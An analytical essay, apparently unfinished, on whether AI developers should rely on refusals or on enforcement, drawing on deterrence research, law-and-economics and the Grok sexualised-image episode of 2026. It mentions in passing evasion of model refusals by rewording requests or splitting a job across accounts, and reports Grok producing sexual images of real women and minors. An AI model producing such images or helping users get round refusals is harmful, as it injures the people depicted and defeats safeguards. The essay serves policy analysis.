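# Misusers whom punishment does not deter, and how AI developers should weigh refusals against enforcement

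## How deterrence works and who escapes it

Companies that build AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have two main ways of trying to keep people from using the models for fraud, hacking and violence. In model-level refusal, the model or a filter attached to it declines a harmful request before giving any output. After-the-fact enforcement begins once somebody has detected misuse. The company can close the account, pass the case to the police or sue, and prosecutors may bring charges.

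A refusal affects everyone who sends the same request, including people with a good reason for it. Refusing those people is called over-refusal. Enforcement spares them, but it works partly through fear of the law, and some users have little to fear. Courts are more lenient with minors, anonymous users are hard to identify, people abroad are hard to prosecute, and a few attackers do not care what happens to them afterwards. Here, a hard-to-deter misuser is someone whose behavior changes little under the threat of legal punishment. The question is whether developers should rely more on refusals and less on bans, police referrals and prosecution because such people exist.

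### The arithmetic of a threat

Deterrence means preventing an act because the would-be offender fears the penalty. The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated the decision to offend as an ordinary choice. On his account a person commits an offence if its expected utility (the value of each possible outcome, weighted by how likely it is) exceeds what the person could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. He wrote the expected utility as

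EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here Y is the income from the offence, counting psychological rewards as well as money, p is the probability of conviction, f is the punishment converted into money, and U is the person's utility function. For someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk, the expression simplifies to Y − pf. If that person would gain nothing by doing something else instead, they offend when the income from the offence is larger than the probability of conviction times the punishment.

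Becker has no separate term for delay. He folds it into f, by counting the cost of prison as a discounted sum of lost earnings and lost freedom. It helps to pull the delay out, because people differ in how much they care about next year. A person then offends when

gain > perceived chance of punishment × perceived cost of punishment × weight for delay

where the weight is 1 for somebody who minds a distant penalty as much as an immediate one, and falls towards 0 for somebody who lives in the present. Criminologists call the three terms on the right certainty, severity and swiftness.

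Suppose a fraud would bring in 500 and the penalty would cost the offender 20,000. If the chance of punishment is 1 per cent, the expected penalty is 200, so the fraud pays. It stops paying when the chance reaches 2.5 per cent, and at 3 per cent the expected penalty is 600. But if the trial is two years away and the offender gives a penalty that distant only 80 per cent of its weight, the 600 counts as 480 and the fraud pays again.

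Deterrence depends on perceived risk. *Toward a Theory of Police Effects* (2016) reports Pickett and Roche's argument that people's sense of their risk of arrest often bears little resemblance to the actual odds. If they are right, a police force could triple its arrests without deterring anyone if nobody noticed the increase. Conversely, a user who overestimates what a company can trace may hold back even when there is little real risk of punishment.

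### Certainty against severity

In the formula, tripling the chance has the same effect as tripling the penalty. A 1 per cent chance of losing 60,000 also comes to 600. Real offenders seem to respond more to the chance than to the penalty. *Deterrence*, a review for economists by the criminologist Daniel Nagin (2013), concluded that studies of police presence consistently find deterrent effects, while studies of lengthening already long prison sentences find a modest effect at most. In *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of another of his 2013 reviews, the US National Institute of Justice called the certainty of capture "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". *Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017), a separate review of the economists' evidence, similarly concluded that crime responds to police and that there is far less evidence that it responds to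 the severity of punishment.

Nagin's later chapter, also titled *Deterrence*, reviews the studies he finds convincing. California's "three strikes" law threatens 25 years or more in prison for a third serious felony. Helland and Tabarrok compared people who had two strikes with people who had been tried for a second strike but convicted of a lesser offence. Arrest rates were about 20 per cent lower among those with two strikes, so the threat deterred some crime, but the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the prevented crimes would have. In Richmond, Virginia, a programme named Project Exile sent gun offenders with felony records to federal courts, where sentences were much longer. Raphael and Ludwig found no apparent deterrent effect.

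Weisburd and two colleagues ran a randomised trial on people who owed court-ordered fines and found that the imminent threat of jail, even for a short stay, was a powerful incentive to pay. They called the result "the miracle of the cells". Nagin takes the name as a reminder that even a sure consequence deters only if the person dislikes it.

He suggests that as sentences get longer, crime falls at first and then levels off. The evidence that harsher sentences deter crime is weak, but it mostly concerns adding years to sentences that were already long. It does not show that a small penalty works no better than none. This matters for AI misuse because a 16-year-old usually faces some penalty, while a fraudster whom no court can reach may face none.

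Becker explained why certainty deters more than severity by arguing that offenders must like risk, at least over the relevant range of punishments. Such a person is deterred more by a rise in the probability of punishment than by an equal percentage rise in the penalty. NIJ's explanation is that criminals know little about the penalties for particular crimes. Nagin points to informal consequences. Family and friends disapprove, and the offender may lose social and economic standing, which can be far worse than the formal sentence. Nagin's explanation is the most useful here because an arrest may trigger these consequences even if the court is later lenient.

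Nagin also divides the chance of punishment into four probabilities: that an offender is apprehended, is prosecuted if apprehended, is convicted if prosecuted, and is sanctioned if convicted. Their product is p. Almost all the evidence that certainty deters concerns apprehension. It is much less clear whether a higher conviction rate among people already in custody would deter anyone. Researchers have studied swiftness less, and Nagin notes that even the theory is ambiguous, since a person facing prison might rationally prefer to get it over with.

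The large effects of police on the street may be a poor guide to what an AI company's monitoring can do. Nagin thinks police deter mainly as "sentinels", whose visible presence prevents crime. When Sherman and Weisburd roughly doubled patrols at randomly chosen crime hot spots, crime calls fell by 6 to 13 per cent. Nagin thinks better investigation after a crime probably does little to raise the risk of capture, and an AI company's enforcement looks more like investigation than like a patrol. The effect of policing also varies by crime. When German soldiers arrested the whole Danish police force in September 1944, street robbery rose sharply but fraud was less affected, and a good deal of AI misuse is closer to fraud than to robbery.

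### Four groups the threat can miss

Different terms can make the inequality fail for different people. The 3 per cent chance of punishment in the example can be treated as the product of a 10 per cent chance that someone identifies the offender and a 30 per cent chance of punishment after that. The gain is still 500, and all the figures are invented.

| Would-be offender | Chance of identification | Chance of punishment once identified | Penalty as felt today | Expected cost |
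|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult within reach of the law | 10% | 30% | 20,000 | 600 |
| Minor | 10% | 30% | 4,000 | 120 |
| Anonymous user | 1% | 30% | 20,000 | 60 |
| Person abroad | 10% | 1% | 20,000 | 20 |
| Indifferent attacker | 10% | 30% | 0 | 0 |

Only the first row comes out above 500.

The minor's 4,000 is a lighter penalty (5,000) multiplied by a weight of 0.8 for delay. *Age and educational track influence adolescent discounting of delayed rewards* describes how psychologists measure that weight by how fast a reward loses its subjective value as the wait for it grows. *Time discounting and criminal behavior* (2016) linked a survey of 13-year-olds to more than 18 years of crime records and found that those with short time horizons had a significantly higher risk of later criminal involvement. The association was about a third as large as the one between intelligence and crime. This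 implies only that a threat has to be nearer or larger to have the same effect on impatient teenagers, not that threats fail on them.

Japanese police have arrested teenagers who used a chatbot to help them attack companies. New America's *The Rise of Youth Cybercrime*, a policy brief from a US think tank, puts the average age at arrest in the United States at 37 for all crimes and 19 for cybercrime, and argues that AI has lowered the skill a young offender needs. The brief also quotes an evaluation of a Dutch programme for young hackers, in which police and prosecutors had the impression that these suspects were unaware of the consequences. That would be a different problem from leniency, because a teenager who has never thought about the penalty sees almost no risk in offending, however severe the law is. A clear warning might then do more than a heavier sentence.

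Deterrence fails at the first step with anonymous users, because they are hard to identify. Someone might open an account with a throwaway email address, hide their location and have the model write phishing messages. Multiplying the legal penalty by ten would in theory bring the expected cost back to 600, but the evidence for deterrence is weakest for harsher penalties and strongest for identifying more users.

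Misusers abroad may escape punishment even when investigators know who they are. Suppose a fraud ring uses a model to write to pensioners in another country, and the ring's own government neither prosecutes nor extradites its members. Investigators might publish the members' names and still never bring them to trial. Being named could still hurt a member who wants to travel or find legitimate work, though presumably not much if the people around them approve of the fraud.

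Even certain capture would not deter the indifferent attacker. A man who plans to die in an attack, and asks a chatbot for help with it, has no later penalty to weigh, so his expected penalty is zero. Each of the other groups would be deterred by some probability of punishment, even if nobody can achieve it in practice. The minor in the table, for example, would hold back once the overall chance of punishment passed 12.5 per cent. The groups also overlap, and a 15-year-old abroad using a false name belongs to three of them.

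### Exemption and insensitivity

The table describes people's legal and practical position but not how they respond to threats, and a low expected penalty is weak evidence of their response. Pogarsky (2002), in *Identifying "Deterrable" Offenders*, tried to measure it directly. He asked 412 university students to imagine that they had been drinking and were deciding whether to drive home, then sorted them into three types based on their answers. "Acute conformists" would obey the law without any threat. "Deterrable" people respond to how likely and how severe the punishment is. "Incorrigibles" offend regardless of either.

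About 21 per cent of the students were acute conformists and 62 per cent were deterrable. The abstract gives 8 per cent for the incorrigibles, but this is presumably a slip, because it also gives 38 per cent as the total unresponsive to threats, which leaves 17 per cent. More than half of the unresponsive students were therefore conformists, who needed no threat. The students were answering a hypothetical question about drink-driving, so the percentages should not be used to estimate AI misuse. The division into three groups does carry over, and a threat of punishment is useful only for the deterrable group.

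A person's type can also vary by crime. *Examining the stability and predictors of deterrability across multiple offense types* (Bouffard, Exum and Niebuhr, 2018) applied Pogarsky's method to 428 prison inmates, using scenarios about drunk driving, aggravated assault and commercial robbery. The same inmate often fell into different types for different crimes. A teenager who isn't worried about being punished for making fake nude images of a classmate may well still fear a bank fraud charge.

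Legal exemption is an imperfect guide to who can be deterred. An adult who repeatedly drives drunk can face the full penalty and ignore it, while even a light penalty can be enough for a minor to take seriously. Schubert and Mulvey's *On Deterrence* describes research by Anwar and Loughran on adolescent offenders, who raised their estimate of the risk of arrest by about 5 per cent on average after each arrest. Deterrence requires such a change in perceived risk. The change doesn't show that they offended less, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that young offenders ignore threats. The same adolescents lowered their estimates when they offended and got away with it. An AI developer's enforcement can therefore raise users' estimates of the risk, but each undetected misuse probably lowers them.

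Whether a person can get around a refusal is a separate question from whether punishment deters them. It depends on skill, persistence and access to other tools, including open-weight models that anyone can download and run without the developer's oversight. A professional fraudster overseas may be beyond the law's reach and also good at rewording requests until the model complies. A 14-year-old may be nearly exempt from punishment but give up at the first refusal. Refusing more requests helps most if the people the law misses are also the ones a refusal stops, and nobody can tell that from their age or location.

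### What enforcement does apart from frightening people

Enforcement can be useful even against someone who does not fear punishment, because it incapacitates as well as deters. To incapacitate is to prevent further acts by removing the ability to commit them. Nagin uses the word for the crimes that prison averts by isolating the offender. An AI developer can incapacitate a misuser by closing their account, which works whether or not they fear punishment. But it lasts only until the person opens another account or moves to a rival's model (criminologists call such a move displacement).

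Enforcement can also intercept a planned attack, even if the attacker does not fear prison. This requires the company to notice that a user is describing an attack and tell the police early enough for them to step in. A company can cut off a user's access without intercepting the attack. Before the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI closed the future attacker's account but did not alert the police. Incapacitation usually starts after at least one misuse, so it usually comes too late to prevent a catastrophe caused by the first.

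So the four groups weaken one function of enforcement, while the others still work to a degree that depends on the facts. People who accept this still disagree about what developers should do. Some want developers to keep the model open to most requests and act against those who misuse it. Others want the model to refuse whenever punishment cannot reach the user, because the refusal may be the only obstacle left. Still others would rather restore deterrence by having developers identify their users and give the riskier capabilities to people who can be held accountable for how they use them.

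## The case for an open tool, with action against those who misuse it

Two separate arguments support a model that answers most requests. The first is that the law should punish people who misuse a tool rather than restrict the tool. The second is that society should protect attackers' targets, such as inboxes and bank accounts, because a model often cannot tell an attack from ordinary work. Only the first argument depends on users fearing punishment, so misusers who don't fear it seriously weaken that argument but hardly affect the second.

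### Punishing the user

In early January 2026, people on the social network X were asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs. The account DogeDesigner wrote that blaming Grok was like blaming a pen for bad writing, according to VOI's *Ask Grok to Create Sexual Content, Elon Musk Warns Users*. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok and owns X, replied that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* (2026) reports that X's new terms of service, in force from 15 January, also make users responsible for the AI content they create.

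On this view, a fraudster is guilty whether they write the letter by hand or have a model write it, because they chose to commit the fraud and knew what the letter was for. But xAI is a poor match for a pen maker, who cannot see what customers write. xAI could inspect each request and decline it, and Grok published the pictures from its own account. DiResta and Szóka (2026), in *Grok, 'Censorship,' & the Collapse of Accountability*, point out that US law also treats the two situations differently. Section 230, the statute that shields online platforms, gives them broad immunity for content that third parties develop but none for content a company develops "in part". DiResta and Szóka think that images Grok generates are therefore not covered by the immunity.

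The argument is stronger when it is based on what a court can know. By the time of a trial, the act is complete, and the court can learn who received the letter and whether any money moved. The defendant can also answer the charge. A model has to decide at once from a few lines of text, and a person it wrongly refuses usually has nobody to appeal to.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) point out in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, that investigators can look at an account's whole history, which may run to hundreds of queries, and can sometimes compare it with an attack that has actually happened. To illustrate how much the history can help, with invented numbers, suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a fraudster, and a certain kind of request is twice as likely to come from a fraudster as from an honest user. After one such request the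 odds of fraud are still only about 1 to 500, so refusing it would almost always mean refusing an honest user. After 15 such requests, the odds would be about 33 to 1 in favour of fraud if each request counted as independent evidence. Requests from one account are not independent, so the evidence would build up more slowly.

However, a filter could check the same history before the model answers the sixteenth request. Much of the investigators' advantage comes from having more evidence, and a developer can get that evidence without waiting for harm. The exception is evidence from the attack itself, which may be the best proof of intent but is available only after someone has been harmed.

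Punishing misusers also leaves lawful users with the full tool. A novelist can write a convincing con man, and a company can test its staff with fake phishing emails. DiResta and Szóka, who are otherwise very critical of Musk, warn that strict liability for every illegal image a company fails to block would lead companies to remove lawful material too. An AI developer facing the same liability would have a similar reason to refuse any doubtful request.

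Supporters of an open tool can accept that threats of punishment don't work on everyone. They can still argue that most users respond to threats, that closing an account works even on someone who isn't afraid, and that it is unfair to restrict everyone because of a minority. The strength of this argument depends on what harm the minority can do before anyone stops them. A bank can refund a small fraud, but nobody can reliably take back a fake nude of a schoolgirl once her classmates have copied it.

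### Protecting the target

Narayanan and Kapoor start with phishing emails, which trick readers into clicking a harmful link or opening a harmful attachment. The email may contain only a deadline reminder and a request to open a document. The malicious part is the web page or the attachment, which the model never sees. They argue that a developer would have to stop a model from writing any emails to stop it from writing phishing emails.

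They make the same argument about biology and disinformation. Most questions that a would-be bioterrorist would ask concern synthetic biology in general, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to rule out helping one. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. They cite research that found true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones did. These users don't have to trick the model into breaking its rules, so making the rules harder to break would not stop them.

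Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences where attackers use the output. For phishing, those defences are email scanners and lists of known malicious addresses, which defenders have been improving for a couple of decades. An email scanner works equally well on a message from a 15-year-old, a gang abroad or somebody who would not mind going to prison. They mention that the risk of suspension or prosecution "might exert a deterrent effect", but their main argument does not depend on it. They also wrote that there was no reliable evidence on how well developers' monitoring worked, because the companies disclosed so little.

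They allow exceptions, which matter a good deal for Grok. They want models to refuse to make sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They originally listed non-consensual intimate images of adults as another exception but withdrew it after a reader objected that a model cannot determine whether the person pictured consented. In their correction they still call a blanket refusal to generate nudes "a worthwhile tradeoff", because the ban burdens lawful users far less than a ban on emails would.

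Cullen O'Keefe replied to them in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. Given the exceptions, the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. They still disagree about how many kinds of misuse resemble phishing and how many resemble child abuse images.

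AI agents may have strengthened the case for refusals since 2024. A chatbot that writes one email lacks the context to tell whether it is part of a scam, but an agent that writes the email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords has most of that context and could refuse with good reason. Careful attackers can respond by splitting the job between several accounts or models, so the argument for an open tool backed by enforcement still partly holds for them.

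Downstream defences also impose burdens, as the authors acknowledge. If any photograph might be fake, everybody has to learn to check photographs. The authors think developers have a moral duty to bear some of these burdens but see no legal tool that would make them. Some targets also have no defence to improve. A bank can scan its email, but a woman whose holiday photo is online has nothing comparable. StopNCII, a service that X has joined, lets people register intimate images so that participating companies can block them, but she cannot register an image that a stranger has not yet made.

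By Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, how much a model should refuse depends on the request. A developer should let the model write emails and should block sexual images of children, whether or not the courts could punish the user.

### The Grok episode

Users of X could reply to somebody's photograph with an instruction to Grok's public account, such as "put her in a bikini". The account then posted the altered picture publicly under the original post, and the person in the photograph received a notification. Interest rose sharply on 31 December 2025, when Elon Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. In a New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from the account in the nine days to 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous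 nine days.

Three groups measured how many of these pictures were sexual. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to sort the pictures and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, drew a random sample. AI Forensics, a French non-profit, published a count on 5 January in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

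| Who measured | Images examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | At least 41% most likely sexualised images of women |
| CCDH | 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | About 65% sexualised images of men, women or children; 101 images sexualised children |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal attire; 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger |

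The shares differ partly because the studies used different definitions. Conger and colleagues counted only images of women and describe their estimate of 1.8 million as conservative. CCDH counted images of anyone in underwear or swimwear and arrived at just over three million. AI Forensics' 2 per cent covers every image of someone who looked young, whether or not the image was sexual.

The most quoted figure is CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children. CCDH found 101 such images in its sample and scaled up to the 4.6 million images Grok generated in the period, a total given in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Allowing only for sampling error, the number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, calls all of them child sexual abuse material, but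 CCDH's definition includes swimwear, so some may not have been illegal everywhere. Even a small fraction of 23,000 would be a very large number of illegal images for one product to make in eleven days.

### What the threat of 3 January did

Musk's warning came on the fourth day of the surge. X's safety account repeated it the same day, adding that X would suspend offenders permanently and work with the police where necessary. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) noted two days later that the company had announced no change to Grok. For a few days, X's policy was therefore close to punishing users and leaving the tool alone.

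Users kept making the images after the warning. X cut back the feature five days later, which it would hardly have needed to do if they had stopped. However, a nine-day total cannot show whether requests dipped after 3 January, and there was no comparison group, such as a similar chatbot whose users received no warning. The warning may have deterred some people while newcomers more than replaced them.

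The threat was also weak. DiResta and Szóka report that X suspended some users, mainly those whose images were close to child abuse material. But on 12 January a legal scholar writing in the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) still could not tell what action, if any, X had taken against anyone. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns Grok Users After CSAM Images* quotes reports in which a user asked Musk how he would "impose legal action upon people in foreign countries". The public replies probably made punishment look even less likely, because anyone could scroll through thousands of requests from named accounts that were still active, and the company's owner had posted a bikini picture of his own as a joke.

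The threat may not have covered most of the images. Musk and X threatened people who made *illegal* content, but most of the pictures showed adults, often in bikinis, and the law on those varies between countries. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images without consent and requires platforms to remove them when someone complains. DiResta and Szóka explain that Congress wrote it with social networks in mind, and that it does not require AI providers to prevent such images from being generated. X's own rules went further than the law and banned sexual objectification without consent, so the company could have suspended these users anyway.

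A defender of punishing users can fairly say that nobody tried the policy properly. Prompt, visible suspensions in the first two days might have done much more. But the Times estimated that Grok was posting about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, far too many for people to investigate one by one, so X would have needed software to find them. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to find such images. X could have run a similar check before Grok posted each picture, which would have left much less to punish. The same is not true of phishing, where the evidence of wrongdoing often appears only after the email has gone out.

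### The restrictions and the arrests

On 8 January X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly, according to Conger and colleagues. On 14 January it blocked all users, "including paid subscribers", from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, according to the announcement quoted in ForkLog's *xAI Restricts Explicit Image Generation on X via Grok*. Grok's account then largely ignored requests for bikinis, but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The separate Grok app and website continued to make sexual images in private.

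The fall after 8 January suggests that obstacles worked faster than the warning had. It does not clearly show that refusals work, because a paywall charges users and links their accounts to a payment rather than blocking requests, and people may have been losing interest in the joke by then. The restrictions also did not undo the earlier harm. Engadget reports that 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still online on 15 January.

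Later tests found gaps. On 9 March, Offlimits, a Dutch centre against online sexual abuse, uploaded one photograph of a real person and got a sexualised video. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit images still on the platform. Hosting old images is a different failure from making new ones, though the difference may not matter much to the women pictured.

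Some users were punished, mostly months later. In July xAI sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man whom police had arrested in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. The company alleges that he uploaded ordinary photographs of adults and children and tried to turn them into explicit ones. It is seeking damages and an order permanently barring him from Grok. According to xAI's complaint, quoted by Brittain (2026) in *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'*, the company had so far in 2026 suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports. xAI said these reports had led to at least 244 arrests.

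That is about one arrest for every 300 reports. The ratio doesn't give a user's chance of arrest, since several reports can concern one person and some arrests will come later. xAI also chose the numbers for a lawsuit in which it wanted to look strict, and they cover half a year of activity on Grok, so it is unclear how many of the 244 arrests were related to the surge in January. They do show that reports about child abuse images reach the police and sometimes produce a case. WPXI's *Pennsylvania man accused of creating AI-generated child pornography faces federal charges* (2026) describes one in which investigators found a man's phone logged in to the Grok account that NCMEC had flagged. However, NCMEC deals with children, while most of the people whom Grok undressed in January were adult women, and xAI's totals give no arrests for images of them.

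In August xAI brought another suit, against an Arkansas photographer accused of making explicit images from pictures of his young clients, according to gen-ai.news' *xAI Sues Photographer, Blaming Him for Sexual Images Created With Grok* (2026). People depicted in such images were already suing xAI. Three Tennessee teenagers had filed a federal complaint in March, and a Wyoming woman later joined it, alleging that her stepfather had made thousands of explicit images from a photograph of her as a child. Datta (2026), in *Wyoming Woman Joins Lawsuit Against Elon Musk's xAI*, quotes her claim that he used Grok because it was "less restrictive than other AI models". Nobody has proved this in court, but if it is true, an open tool attracts misusers whom other companies' models refuse, as well as failing to stop them.

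### Whether the user's guilt clears the company

xAI's lawyers made the argument from user responsibility before the Amsterdam District Court in March 2026, and lost. Offlimits had asked for an injunction in summary proceedings, a fast procedure for urgent cases. Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*, reports that the court rejected the claim that liability lay with those who write the prompts. It held that xAI controlled what Grok could do and was therefore the right party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it was also liable alongside the users. Legal scholars call a company in that position a gatekeeper.

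The ruling separates the user's guilt from the company's duty, which the pen comparison conflates. A user can be fully guilty of making an image while the company still has a duty to prevent it, and punishing the user doesn't discharge that duty.

The court ordered xAI to stop generating sexual images of Dutch residents without their explicit consent, and set a penalty of €100,000 a day. Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, says the penalty is capped at €10 million. xAI had argued both that its safeguards now made child abuse images impossible and that no safeguard could offer a 100 per cent guarantee. The second claim is surely right, and it supports DiResta and Szóka's worry about over-censorship, because a company fined for every miss will block many lawful pictures to be safe. That loss seems small for edits that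 undress real people, but it would be much larger for emails or biology.

DiResta and Szóka attribute the January restrictions to foreign regulators and public outrage. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Britain and France had opened investigations. If DiResta and Szóka are right, a threat worked within two weeks, but its target was a single company that every regulator could find.

Formal penalties against the company have been slow as well. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened its case on 12 January and can fine X up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue. By the October update of its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and had issued no provisional findings. Stanciuc's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026) reports that the British MP Jess Asato went to the High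 Court herself in July to ask for permanent safeguards in Grok. The European Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025, but Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026) reports that the fine concerned matters such as X's blue checkmarks, not Grok's images.

The Commission had still not decided its inquiry into Grok on 3 December 2026, when Vergnolle wrote that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned the chatbot. According to internal documents she cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect the week she wrote, and she questions whether a new prohibition is the best approach when regulators have yet to enforce existing rules.

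## The case for refusal where punishment cannot reach

Economists who study the law have long asked when a society should prevent a harmful act and when it should wait and penalise whoever commits it. Their answer depends largely on whether a penalty can reach the wrongdoer, so their work provides the best-developed argument for refusing people whom punishment can't reach. The main authors wrote about what the law should require of factories, internet providers and websites, but some of their findings still hold when an AI company decides for itself what its model will refuse.

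### Fences and fines

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell compared two ways of controlling dangerous activities. Liability makes people pay for harm after they cause it, while regulation makes them follow an authority's rules from the start. He argued that the choice between the two depends on four things: whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

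The mathematics is in a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). Suppose someone can spend an amount x on care, and the chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If an accident does harm h, society would want the person to minimise x + p(x) × h. Someone who faces only the threat of a lawsuit will instead minimise

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where q is the chance that a victim sues and y is everything the person owns. The threat has its full effect only if a suit is certain and the person could pay for all the harm. Take a harm of 1,000,000, savings of 20,000 and a one in ten chance of a suit. The person then behaves as if the harm were only 2,000. Lawyers call people who cannot pay for the harm they cause judgment-proof. Shavell (2005) later argued that such people also take up harmful activities too often, besides being careless about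 them.

Regulation has a different weakness. The authority cannot tell how risky each person is, so it sets a single standard suited to the average risk, which requires too much care from safe people and too little from dangerous ones. Shavell proves that regulation still beats liability once q or y is low enough. If the threat of a suit still has some force, it is best to use both, and the standard can often be looser than under regulation alone, because liability pushes riskier people to take more care than the standard requires. If the threat is very weak, adding liability to regulation gains nothing.

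A refusal policy resembles that single standard, since a model that has only the question to go on gives a nurse and a poisoner the same answer. The parallel is imperfect, because the people in Shavell's analysis cause accidents through carelessness, while a fraudster intends harm. But it suggests that a developer whose bans and police referrals deter misusers can make its model more permissive than a developer whose penalties do not.

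Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, extends the comparison to crime and to physical barriers. If people who pollute a reservoir are hard to catch, a fence may work better than a fine, and may be cheaper than posting police around the water. But prevention can also be absurdly expensive, as it would be if society put a police officer in every car to stop bad driving.

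A middle course is to penalise the dangerous act whether or not harm follows. Shavell imagines an act that brings someone a benefit of 50 and has a 10 per cent chance of doing harm of 1,000. If the penalty comes only after harm, it deters only people who have at least 500 to lose, because a 10 per cent chance of losing 500 is an expected loss of 50. A penalty of 100 that is certain to follow the act deters anyone who has at least 50 to lose. Closing an account because its owner asked for help with an attack is a penalty of this kind. It can come before the harm, but somebody has to notice the request, and it deters only people who would mind losing the account.

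Shavell argues that the less an authority knows about whether an act is dangerous, the later it should step in. Police who cannot tell which gun owners will threaten somebody may do better to let people carry guns and punish those who brandish them. The phishing email that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss is similar, because the text can look the same whether or not the sender is honest.

Fire safety relies on both regulation and liability. Regulators require sprinklers, which they can easily judge and check, and rely on the threat of lawsuits to discourage people from keeping oily rags in a storage closet. By analogy, a model would refuse plainly harmful requests, and enforcement would deal with the ambiguous ones. Supporters of an open tool could accept most of that. It is harder to decide how to handle ambiguous requests when enforcement will not reach some of the people making them.

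### Enlisting a gatekeeper

The state cannot prevent all misconduct itself, so it sometimes makes private parties help. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, used the term gatekeeper liability for penalising private parties who could have disrupted misconduct by withholding their cooperation. Accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud are the familiar example.

Hamdani (2002), in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?*, applied Kraakman's framework to internet service providers (ISPs), by which he meant web hosts and sites with user posts as well as companies that sell internet access. As he uses it, the framework supports enlisting a gatekeeper only when penalties on wrongdoers are inadequate and the gatekeeper can prevent the misconduct at a reasonably low cost. Hamdani thought penalties were plainly inadequate online. Record companies struggled to trace the people who were copying music,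 and those they did trace were often teenagers or students with no money to pay damages.

A gatekeeper also has to be hard to avoid. A bank that turns away a money launderer achieves little if another bank will take him. This matters a lot for AI because a user whom one model refuses can often try another.

The legal scholars Lichtman and Posner (2004) argued in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* that ISPs should bear some liability for the worms and viruses that pass through their networks. They use the example of a delivery van that hits a pedestrian. If the driver is easy to identify and can pay, it hardly matters whether the law holds him or the retailer he works for liable, because the two can settle by contract who pays and who inspects the van. If the driver is poor or cannot be identified, the retailer can leave him liable for damages he will never pay. This gives the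 law a reason to hold the retailer responsible, especially if the retailer can screen and monitor its drivers.

Lichtman and Posner think the people behind computer viruses are "too often beyond the effective reach of law". Attackers send their messages by convoluted routes, and a virus may sit idle until its source is hard to trace. Some estimates put the cost of a prominent outbreak in the billions, far more than its author is likely to own. Prison could in theory make up for unpaid damages, but they doubt that any workable sentence is long enough to deter people when the chance of arrest is small and the losses are huge. Juries are reluctant to impose long terms for non-violent crimes, and the threat of prison doesn't deter further harm by an offender who already faces the maximum. A shorter version by Lichtman alone, in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation*, adds that many hackers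 live overseas.

Most of the precautions they suggest would help enforcement. An ISP could compare a subscriber's traffic with their usual pattern, as banks do with card payments, or keep records that police could obtain with a warrant. It could also slow or cut a connection that suddenly starts sending copies of the same code, which is closer to a refusal. Their argument therefore gives a company a reason to act when the law cannot reach its users, but it does not show that refusing requests is the best way to act.

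They also accept that being able to stop a wrong does not always create a duty to stop it. A telephone company could catch crank callers by watching everyone's calling patterns, but this would invade privacy and disrupt too many honest calls. But they criticize companies that arrange to be powerless, such as taxi firms that register each cab as a separate corporation. An AI developer that deliberately kept no records of how people used its model would be open to the same criticism.

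*The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation*, an OECD working paper, describes a similar shift towards gatekeepers in the fight against botnets, or networks of infected computers. Measures aimed at the computers' owners helped but did not reduce the problem enough, so researchers turned their attention to ISPs.

### Anonymous speakers

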